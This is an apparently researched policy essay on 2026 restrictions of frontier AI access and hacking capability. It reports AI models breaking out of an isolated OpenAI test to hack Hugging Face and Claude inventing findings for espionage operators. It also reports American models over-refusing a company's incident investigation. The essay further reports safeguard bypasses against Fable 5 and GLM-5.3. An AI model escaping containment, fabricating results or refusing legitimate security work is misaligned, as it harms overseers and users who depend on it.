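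- Anthropic admits only adults to Claude, which avoids the need for a version for teenagers but not the need to detect them.

An age-prediction system that treats users as children when it is unsure will wrongly limit some adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a million users are minors, and that the system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would limit 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. One in three of the limited users would be an adult. Safety classifiers produce false positives in the same way, but minors are far more common among users than attackers are, so a much smaller share of the age-prediction system's blocks is mistaken.

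An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor can restore full access by proving her age, for example with a selfie, but she has to hand over sensitive data to correct OpenAI's mistake. Laws that protect children push labs to collect information about users that privacy laws discourage them from collecting. This conflict affected OpenAI, which launched age prediction later in the EU than elsewhere, citing regional requirements.

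It is much less clear whether the limits make children safer, and the number of accounts a company has closed doesn't show this. A teenager who loses a companion on Character.AI may talk to a friend instead, or may move to an app with weaker safeguards or an open-weight model without an age check. A useful study would track what teenagers do after a limit takes effect and compare their wellbeing with that of teenagers it did not affect.

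### Customers owned from China

In September 2025, Anthropic began to exclude companies based on who owns them. Its terms already barred use from China and certain other unsupported regions, but some companies from those regions had kept their access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule covers any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates (Daily Tribune (2025)). For example, a software firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese company owned 51% of it.

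Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese-owned firms. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad may find that pressure hard to resist. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Anthropic feared such subsidiaries could use its technology for military purposes.

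No known US law required Anthropic's ownership rule, which came nine months before the Commerce Department's letter. American sanctions use a similar threshold, blocking any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, but the government names those parties, whereas Anthropic applied its threshold to ownership by any company in a country. Chinese law doesn't explain the rule either. China had blocked ChatGPT since early 2023 and requires AI services to register, so an American lab had little prospect of selling there, but those restrictions don't stop a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary from buying Claude.

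Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could reduce its revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which is a large loss for a voluntary restriction. A lab that risks so much probably takes the danger seriously, but Anthropic also benefited, because some Chinese companies are rivals that it has accused of distilling Claude.

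Ownership is an imprecise guide to risk. The rule treats a Chinese-owned carmaker's customer-service team the same as a military contractor, and it doesn't stop a spy who opens an account through a company whose shareholders don't trigger it. It is still narrower than the June order, and Anthropic could apply it to business customers by checking company records rather than each user's nationality. The excluded companies could use Chinese models instead, many of which are open-weight.

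## Do access restrictions stop the attackers they are aimed at?

Restricting a hosted model prevents an attack only if the attacker would have used that model, cannot get around the restriction, and has no alternative that is nearly as good. In 2026 the best closed models were clearly ahead of anything an attacker could download, but most published estimates put that lead at only four to seven months. That can be enough time for defenders to repair a good deal of software.

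### An accounting of harm prevented

The benefit of a restriction can be estimated by multiplying three shares:

harm prevented = share of attackers who would use the model × share of those whom the rule stops × share of their harm that the next-best tool could not supply

The formula is an illustration, not an established method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of attackers would use a new model, that a rule keeps half of them from using it, and that those it blocks could still do 70% of their harm with another tool. The rule would then prevent 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6% of the harm.

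Even a rule that stopped all of those attackers would prevent only 12%. If somebody published an equally good model, the third share would fall to zero, and even perfect enforcement would prevent nothing. The shares should also be based on harm rather than the number of people, since one espionage group may do more damage than a thousand petty thieves.

The formula leaves out the lab's ability to monitor a hosted model's users and cut them off, which the lab loses when they switch to a downloaded open-weight model. In the example, the attackers whom the rule blocks account for 20% of all harm. If the lab would have prevented a fifth of that harm by cutting them off, they would have done 16% without the rule. With the rule, they switch to an open-weight model and do 14%, so the rule prevents 2% of all harm instead of 6%. If the lab would have prevented three-tenths, the rule would make no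 difference to the total harm.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes use into places with less oversight. His evidence comes from AI chip smuggling and from office workers. In one survey of 302 security leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This suggests that people readily get around bans, but office workers' behaviour is weak evidence of how many hackers would switch to less supervised AI.

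### How much worse is the next-best tool?

The third share is the easiest to investigate, because testers can give two models the same task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. The results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) depend heavily on the task.

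The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models produced full exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 produced none, but it got partway on many and scored 32% overall.

The second test was the simulated break-in where Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The target is a company network of about 20 machines, and the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models.

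An attacker can partly make up for a low success rate by retrying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would succeed about 52% of the time, which is not far below the best model's success rate on a single attempt. Retrying was easier in the simulated network than it would be in a real one, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Retrying helps much less with the browser exploits, where Kimi K3 never succeeded. So the third share could be close to one for an attack that needs a new browser exploit, and much lower for an attack on a badly protected office network.

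UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. The gap they measured is what an attacker loses when he is denied an unrestricted model, such as Mythos 5. An attacker limited to Fable 5 would have faced its classifiers, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work, so the freely available Kimi K3 may have been more useful to him. Anthropic's comparison tests after the June order suggest the same, since weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

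### How long does a lead last?

Another model soon overtook Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. On August 14, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so capable at hacking. Selected security partners got access first, as in Project Glasswing, but on a much shorter timetable.

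Anthropic then tested the published model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's tests. The table compares Anthropic's exploit results with the July assessment and with tests by the security company Irregular. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the exploit results, and *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) describes Irregular's tests.

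| Tester and task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI: full browser exploits, 41 tasks | Kimi K3: 0 | Best models: 20 on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI: whole network attack, 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Best two models: 6 and 7 |
| Anthropic: full browser exploits, 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular: attack scenarios completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

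GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on this benchmark less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free Chinese rival as unsafe, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with the newest closed models. The best closed models produced full exploits on about half the tasks in the July assessment, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in only about one attempt in seven in Anthropic's tests. Newer models or a different test set-up could explain that difference. There is also reason to discount some of GLM-5.3's results. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that the model had drawn on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight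 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too, so their scores may also be inflated.

Several groups have used such scores to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with the closed models that reached the same level earlier. It puts the gap at four to seven months for models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. US government testers also estimated a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates six to seven months using an index that combines many benchmarks.

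A few months is a large difference when models improve this fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

The closed models have also kept improving. On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats: the labs' safeguards were off, nobody was responding to alarms, and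 a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

These results mean that a rule naming particular models, as the Commerce Department's letter did, loses most of its value within about half a year. Restricting each new model as it comes out keeps attackers a few months behind for as long as the closed labs stay ahead, but it requires a decision on every release.

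### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The size of the lead also depends on which skill an attacker lacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the June order, reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It treats finding flaws and writing exploits for them as separate skills, though Anthropic had advertised them together.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which was publicly available with safeguards, was two to three months ahead of the same trend. By this measure, an attacker limited to GPT-5.5 in June would have been four or five months behind one with access to Mythos Preview.

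The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding flaws is much weaker. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 baseline in April, and 262% above it in May. A far better model may explain the rise, but so may the budget. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

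A hacking contest in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and others. Tenzai's staff are experts, so the result reflects their skill as much as the models' abilities, but attackers can be experts too.

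Withholding Mythos therefore did more to keep attackers from getting exploits than from finding flaws. This still helped, because a break-in usually needs both a flaw and an exploit. The third share in the formula was thus lower for attackers who could write their own exploits.

### Which models do attackers use?

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its state-sponsored operators chose a hosted American model, although they could have run an open-weight one without any lab seeing them. This suggests that some state attackers will accept the risk of detection to get a better tool.

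The campaign was less sophisticated than its automation might suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the hacking tools were mostly open source and that the coordination and volume were new. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. A better model might have spared them this checking, and the scheme might have been impractical with a worse one.

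A year later, in November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The use of open models shows that many attackers don't need frontier models. The resold access shows that a rule about who may open an account does not stop everyone, which lowers the second share in the formula.

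Attackers may use open models because restrictions have shut them out of better ones, which would mean the restrictions are working. Or they may prefer open models because they cost less. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also made the least progress. For a criminal who tries thousands of weakly protected targets, price could easily matter more than ability.

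Neither case shows what share of attackers use each model. Labs publish cases of misuse they see on their own services, so hosted models probably make up a larger share of published cases than of actual attacks. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on rented machines leaves no record with Moonshot.

### Does nationality identify attackers?

The June order sorted users by nationality. A reasonable argument for this is that foreign intelligence services are among the most dangerous attackers and most of their officers are foreigners. But a characteristic that is common among attackers can still be almost useless for deciding whom to block.

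Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 300 million users, 100 million of them American, and that 3,000 of the users are attackers, 2,700 of them foreign.

| Group | Users | Attackers | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 100 million | 300 | 1 in 333,000 |
| Foreigners | 200 million | 2,700 | 1 in 74,000 |

In this example, a foreigner is 4.5 times as likely as an American to be an attacker. A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would remove 90% of the attackers, but it would also turn away about 74,000 harmless people for each attacker removed. If half the foreign attackers passed as American, the ban would remove only 45% of all attackers. It would still turn away almost every harmless foreigner, because they would have no reason to lie about their nationality.

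State groups are probably better than most at hiding who they are, so a nationality rule is likely to be weakest against the attackers it is meant for. Anthropic's terms already barred use from China when the company detected the espionage campaign. The ban did not stop the group, and Anthropic caught it through its behaviour. One case can't show how many other attackers the ban deterred, but it does show that a check on behaviour can catch a user whom a rule about origin misses.

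Restrictions based on nationality also don't stop attackers from using models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released within four days of the Commerce Department's letter. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed roughly in the range of Claude in narrow tests of finding flaws.

### What can a few months buy?

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to prepare before other labs catch up. A closed lab that develops a dangerous ability first gives it to defenders, who find and repair the flaws that the model can exploit. Those flaws are gone by the time an open-weight model has the same ability. Because the repairs last, the benefit can outlast the lab's lead.

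Both labs and governments reason this way. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a "narrowing window" in which trusted defenders should get the best models before attackers widely use similar ones. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

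The argument is most persuasive for state attackers. They go after well-protected targets, where weaker models fail, and they have skilled staff who can use a strong one well. Suppose that 90% of state groups would use the best model, that a rule stops a fifth of them, and that those it stops lose 60% of their effect. The rule would then prevent 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 11%, of the harm they do. For ordinary criminals, the figures might be 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 2%. So a rule could prevent a larger share of the harm from states, even if most of them evade it. The 60% may be too high, though, because a large state can also use its own experts and models from its own labs.

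How useful the time is depends on how fast people repair software. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. To repair 10,000 flaws within a five-month lead, the software's maintainers would have to finish about 67 a day. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version. AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws, but it does much less to speed up installation at a hospital that can take its systems offline only one night a month.

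A published repair also helps attackers, because it draws their attention to a flaw that remains in every copy nobody has updated. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. Kumari reports that the model produced a working exploit after eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. If a programmer publishes a repair on Monday, a company that installs it on Friday may be exposed for most of the week.

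Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also tells them to take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, so a lack of advice is evidently not what holds many organisations back. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. Delaying attacks by more months will not by itself fix these weaknesses.

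A lead therefore helps most where one company can repair its software and update users' machines automatically, as browser makers do, and least where old equipment and small budgets delay repairs. This also makes the June order hard to defend as a way of giving defenders time. It kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, which is little time for repairs outside the most urgent government systems, and it took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were supposed to be using the lead. Anthropic's voluntary programme had given defenders far more time by keeping Mythos Preview from the public while they worked with it.

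### Break-ins that began inside the labs

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no outside attacker. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the company's working systems. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company. OpenAI's agents also got into Australia's public health insurance system.

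No customer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so limits on public access, such as a nationality check, a stricter classifier on the public service or a smaller list of trusted partners, could not have prevented it. Delaying a release doesn't help either, because the lab keeps testing and using the model in the meantime. The White House framework's limits on a lab's own staff may also come too late.

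Woodward and Rogoyski object that much of the press coverage, by describing OpenAI's models as having gone rogue, shifts attention from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models pursued the task they had been given, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that regulators have focused too much on the terms of public release. OpenAI also had reason to expect trouble, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack, as Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*.

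The incident nevertheless supports one part of the case for restricting access. AISI's test networks are simulations without human defenders, so they leave some doubt about what a model could do to a real company. The models got into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone intending them to. With reduced safeguards, an attacker who wanted to get in could presumably have done at least as much.

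## Who else loses access, and how do they respond?

The June order cut off far more harmless users than attackers, but the documented losses are modest. Most of the large losses cited in the debate depend on forecasts of how customers and governments will behave, which the usage data published so far can't confirm.

### Security teams

On Sunday, June 14, security professionals sent an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the controls on both models. More than 100 people had signed by the time SC Media covered it. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the Amazon bypass only let people review code for security problems, which isn't an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi K2.7 could do the same. They also said defenders needed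 such tools to fix old and new code before attackers could exploit it.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, and get back every security bug. He said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

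The signatories' argument partly works against them, because if other models could do the same code review, defenders could switch to them too, and losing Fable 5 for a few weeks did them little harm. The vetted organisations that lost Mythos 5 had a stronger complaint, since by Stamos's account Fable could not replace it. Some waited two weeks and others longer. No attack is known to have succeeded because a defender lacked either model, though a victim would have trouble proving that this was the cause.

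One security team did turn to a Chinese model, but because of the labs' safeguards rather than the order. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic U.S. senators, OpenAI's models broke into another company in July, and that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work. Fable 5 was already back online by then.

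### Businesses that had started to use Fable 5

Customers' Fable 5 sessions ended in an error on Friday night. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions went to Opus 4.8 or the customer's default model, but software requests that specified Fable 5 failed. If our programmer had used Fable 5 in an automatic code check, the check would have failed until she changed the model.

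Anthropic had offered subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, but they had access for only three days. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that those who had upgraded after June 9 could cancel by June 20 for a partial refund. When the model returned, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until July 7, which partly made up for the lost access.

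Legion, the legal software company that sued, described its loss as existential, but Lutnick lifted the controls before a court could test that claim. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that the government had revoked a technology that customers "ran in production". Few customers can have depended on it heavily after three days, and the same article says Indian developers had only begun to experiment with it. The research firm Forrester also judged the direct losses limited for this reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the shutdown's effect on usage.

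Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for any losses. The order also created work for companies that had never used Fable 5, because Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Nobody has published a total for either the losses or the added work.

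### Foreign staff and smaller labs

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models they had helped to build, and for Fable 5 the ban lasted until June 30. The order exempted citizens and permanent residents, so an engineer born in India who holds a green card could have kept working. The number of people affected is not public. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, conclude that a ban of this kind locks out most of the labs' own engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. But that figure includes citizens and permanent residents, so the share locked out is probably well below 70%. No employee is known to have left the country or the company because of the order.

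The documented harm to smaller labs is that they don't know the rules. A lab that can't read the definition of a "state-of-the-art" model can't tell whether to plan for a government review of up to 30 days. If it spends $10 million a month (an invented figure), an unexpected 30-day delay costs it $10 million before its first sale. No small lab is known to have lost a sale or postponed a launch for this reason.

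Groups well outside the industry demanded that the framework be published. The free-market R Street Institute and consumer groups such as Public Citizen, which rarely agree on regulation, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### Did customers move to Chinese or European models?

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* measured each lab's share of the tokens, or short pieces of text, that developers sent through the service. The table groups some labs together.

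| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share after the order, mostly to Z.ai, but the numbers don't establish that. Anthropic's share was unusually high in the week it launched Fable 5, and measured from the week before the launch, it fell only 1.5 points. Total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic handled over a fifth more text at the end of June than at the beginning.

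Z.ai's gain coincided with the release of GLM-5.2, which cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. The daily figures help to separate the two events. From June 13 to 15, when Fable 5 was already offline but GLM-5.2 was not yet out, traffic to Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual level. It jumped on June 16, the day Z.ai announced the new model. Some developers may have been waiting for a better substitute than GLM-5.1, but the timing fits a product launch better than a flight from Anthropic. (The older model's traffic also means that Z.ai's earlier share was between 1% and 2%, not zero.)

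The Chinese labs in the table did not gain as a group either. Together they held 67.6% of traffic in the week of the order and 65.8% two weeks later, so most of Z.ai's gain seems to have come from other Chinese labs. Labs missing from the table may account for the small drop.

Developers on OpenRouter had been turning to Chinese models for months. Chinese open models have grown from a small fraction of usage to more than half since March, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies already held the top four places in the week of the order. Price is an obvious reason. A million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to SBS Star's *Don’t Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market*.

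OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who buys directly from a lab or through a cloud company. Mistral, the leading European lab, doesn't appear in the table, so these figures give no evidence about a move to European models.

Anthropic's sales are also inconclusive. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $16.3 billion for the first half, which implies $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore grew by about 150% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Growth slowed after the order, but the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to unpopular models, Fable's data retention rules and stronger competition from OpenAI.

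Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give a figure for the June losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses", but that warning is about the Pentagon dispute. For measures like the June order, the company warned of reputational harm.

The public data therefore cannot show whether the order made customers switch, but records of individual accounts might. A researcher could use them to check whether customers who used Fable 5 in its first three days later moved more of their spending to other labs than similar customers who had not used it.

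Confident claims about switching suppliers are mostly predictions. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, asserts that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers and expects them to end up with Chinese ones, but he offers no usage data. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the weaker claim that countries may choose to turn elsewhere. The five senators cite a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise reflects investors' expectations, and the release of GLM-5.2 at about the same time may have contributed to it.

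### What allied governments did

French politicians who agree on little else took the order as a warning about depending on American AI. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes Gabriel Attal, who leads President Macron's party, calling Anthropic the Americans' Strait of Hormuz, after the channel through which much of the world's oil passes. Jordan Bardella on the far right wanted faster support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left saw proof that France urgently needed independence. Within two days, the European Commission had warned Washington over the restrictions, according to Euronews' *IA : Bruxelles met en garde Washington sur les restrictions visant Anthropic* (2026).

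At the G7 summit that week, Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist". According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), he warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off like a light.

On June 16, four days after the order, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised another €655 million of public investment in AI so that France would not depend on partners able to cut off access. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* reports two procurement decisions made around the same time. The domestic intelligence agency would drop the American data company Palantir, and a million civil servants would get an assistant that runs on Mistral's models, for about €700,000 in total.

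The order probably affected how Lecornu justified these decisions more than whether he made them. Governments rarely put together €655 million in four days, and he spoke on the eve of a large technology fair in Paris. Ten thousand civil servants had already tried the assistant. Palantir had no part in the Fable dispute, although its contract raised the same worry about dependence. The European Commission had presented its plans for homegrown AI earlier in June. In Britain, the AI minister responded to the shutdown by citing a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, but there is no sign that the shutdown prompted the investment.

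Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation above €21 billion, from investors including the EU and Samsung, according to mitk.am's *Ինչպես է Էմանուել Մակրոնը Ֆրանսիայի սիրելի արհեստական ինտելեկտին բերել համաշխարհային ասպարեզ* (2026). The order may have helped its sales pitch, but the company had been building ties with the French state since 2023, and investors have not said that the order influenced their decision.

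None of this spending comes close to that of American companies. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls the €655 million derisory. It is about a thousandth of the $725 billion that Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest technology companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for most countries to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because costs at the frontier multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year. They think countries can realistically control where models run, how public bodies use them and what happens to the data. The French assistant is a modest example of such control, and it would keep working if Washington cut off access to Claude.

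### Encryption and GPS

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, an American one with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys, which anyone could break by trying about a trillion combinations. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez did so in eight days with about 120 computers. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

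Like those limits, the June order restricted a tool that defenders needed while foreign substitutes were available. The encryption rules also weakened the security of people they weren't aimed at. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force modern websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which many servers still accepted.

Encryption is a much better precedent for open-weight models than for Fable 5. It spread because its mathematics was public and a small team could write a good program. Published knowledge isn't enough for a small team to build a frontier model. The US government can switch off a hosted model, but it could never recall an encryption program once someone had copied it.

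GPS is closer to a hosted model because users receive a service without holding the system that produces it. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and reserved the precise signal for its own and allied forces. The European Commission proposed a European system, Galileo, in 1999, partly to avoid depending on a foreign military. European governments still approved its development in March 2002, almost two years after the US stopped degrading the civilian signal, though Europe also wanted the industry and the jobs.

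Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, fourteen years after its approval. It was still useful despite the delay, because people still needed to locate a phone to within a few metres and phones could combine its signals with those of GPS. A European lab, by contrast, has to match competitors whose models keep improving. If costs kept growing at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give, matching the leaders in five years would cost between 32 and about 525 times as much as it does today. The GPS case is therefore a reason to expect allied programmes to outlast the June order, but little reason to expect them to produce a rival to Fable.

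### Was the interruption too short to matter?

Supporters of the order can reply that the controls lasted 18 days, that Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, and that everyone got Fable 5 back. Financial forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, partly support them. After the controls ended, it estimated that half to three-quarters of the harm they had done to Anthropic's outlook in its pessimistic scenarios would reverse. This estimate is modeled rather than measured, and it still includes some of the added risk.

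The threat of withdrawal may also have improved the safeguards. Without it, Anthropic might not have built the new classifier or promised testers earlier access so quickly. But the classifier produced more false positives, and a two-week deadline might have produced the same repair while the model stayed online.

Customers also have to consider the risk of another outage, so the length of this one is a poor measure of its cost. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could recur. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company expects a 5% chance each year of another 19-day outage, which would cost it $10,000 a day. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $10,000, or $9,500 a year, so it could reasonably pay up to that amount annually to keep a second model ready.

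For most companies this is a manageable expense rather than a reason to abandon American AI. Their choice of backup depends on which restriction they fear. A second American lab would protect them against an order like the one in June, which named a single company. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would keep running even if Washington restricted all American frontier models at once.

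## What would a better-targeted restriction look like?

A narrower response to the Amazon report was technically possible in June. Anthropic's classifiers already checked every request to Fable 5, so the lab could have blocked all requests to find software flaws until it repaired the bypass. Our programmer would have lost that one function for a couple of weeks and kept the rest of the model, regardless of her citizenship.

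### Narrowing by act, person and time

A restriction can be limited to certain requests, certain users or a set period. The table gives a workable version of each of five designs.

| Design | Trigger | Who is blocked | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a capability | A request for a working exploit, for example | Anyone who makes it | The lab | Report of a mistaken block |
| Vetted access | The same request | People who have not passed vetting | The lab, sometimes with officials | Written reasons and a second reviewer |
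| Identity check on high-risk use | The same request | People who cannot or will not identify themselves | The lab or a verification company | Other documents, checked by a person |
| Staged release | A test result above a threshold | Everyone outside the first group, until a set date | The lab or an agency | Release on that date unless officials justify more delay |
| Temporary emergency order | Evidence of imminent serious harm | Whoever the order names | An official | A prompt hearing, then a court |

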